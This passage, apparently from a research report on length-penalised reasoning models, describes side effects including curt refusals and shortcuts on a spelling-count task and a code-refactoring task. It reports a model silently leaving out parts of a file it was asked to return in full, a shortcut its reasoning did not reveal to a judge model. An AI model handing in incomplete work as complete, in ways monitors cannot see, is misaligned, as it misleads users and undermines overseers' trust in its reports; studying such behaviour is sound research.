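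### Shortcuts, stated and unstated

The same researchers looked for other side effects. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, the penalised models gave more curt refusals and fewer explained ones, while overall compliance changed little. In 100 ordinary chat requests, a judge found no clear difference in the answers' hallucination, confusion, tone or amount of information.

The penalised model took shortcuts on two tasks. In one, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained a single error, "independant". The original model usually recited the text word by word and was right in 94 of 100 attempts, while the penalised model was right in 84. In half of its failures, the penalised model had decided to check whole paragraphs at a time and found no mistakes. It stated this choice at the start of its reasoning, so a reader could have caught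 it. Telling the model to work step by step restored the original method.

The other task was to move a method out of a class and return the complete revised code. On two such problems, the most heavily penalised model wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the old method had been. It then often stopped, leaving out the remaining methods, which needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, the model included it, and its performance recovered fully.

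They regard this as mild laziness because the model still made every substantive change, but a user who asked for the full file and ran it would find parts of the program missing. The mathematics training may have encouraged this, since a correct final number earned full credit no matter how little text accompanied it, and the length penalty applied to the answer as well as the reasoning.

Unlike the spelling shortcut, the decision to omit methods left no trace in the reasoning that a judge model could detect.
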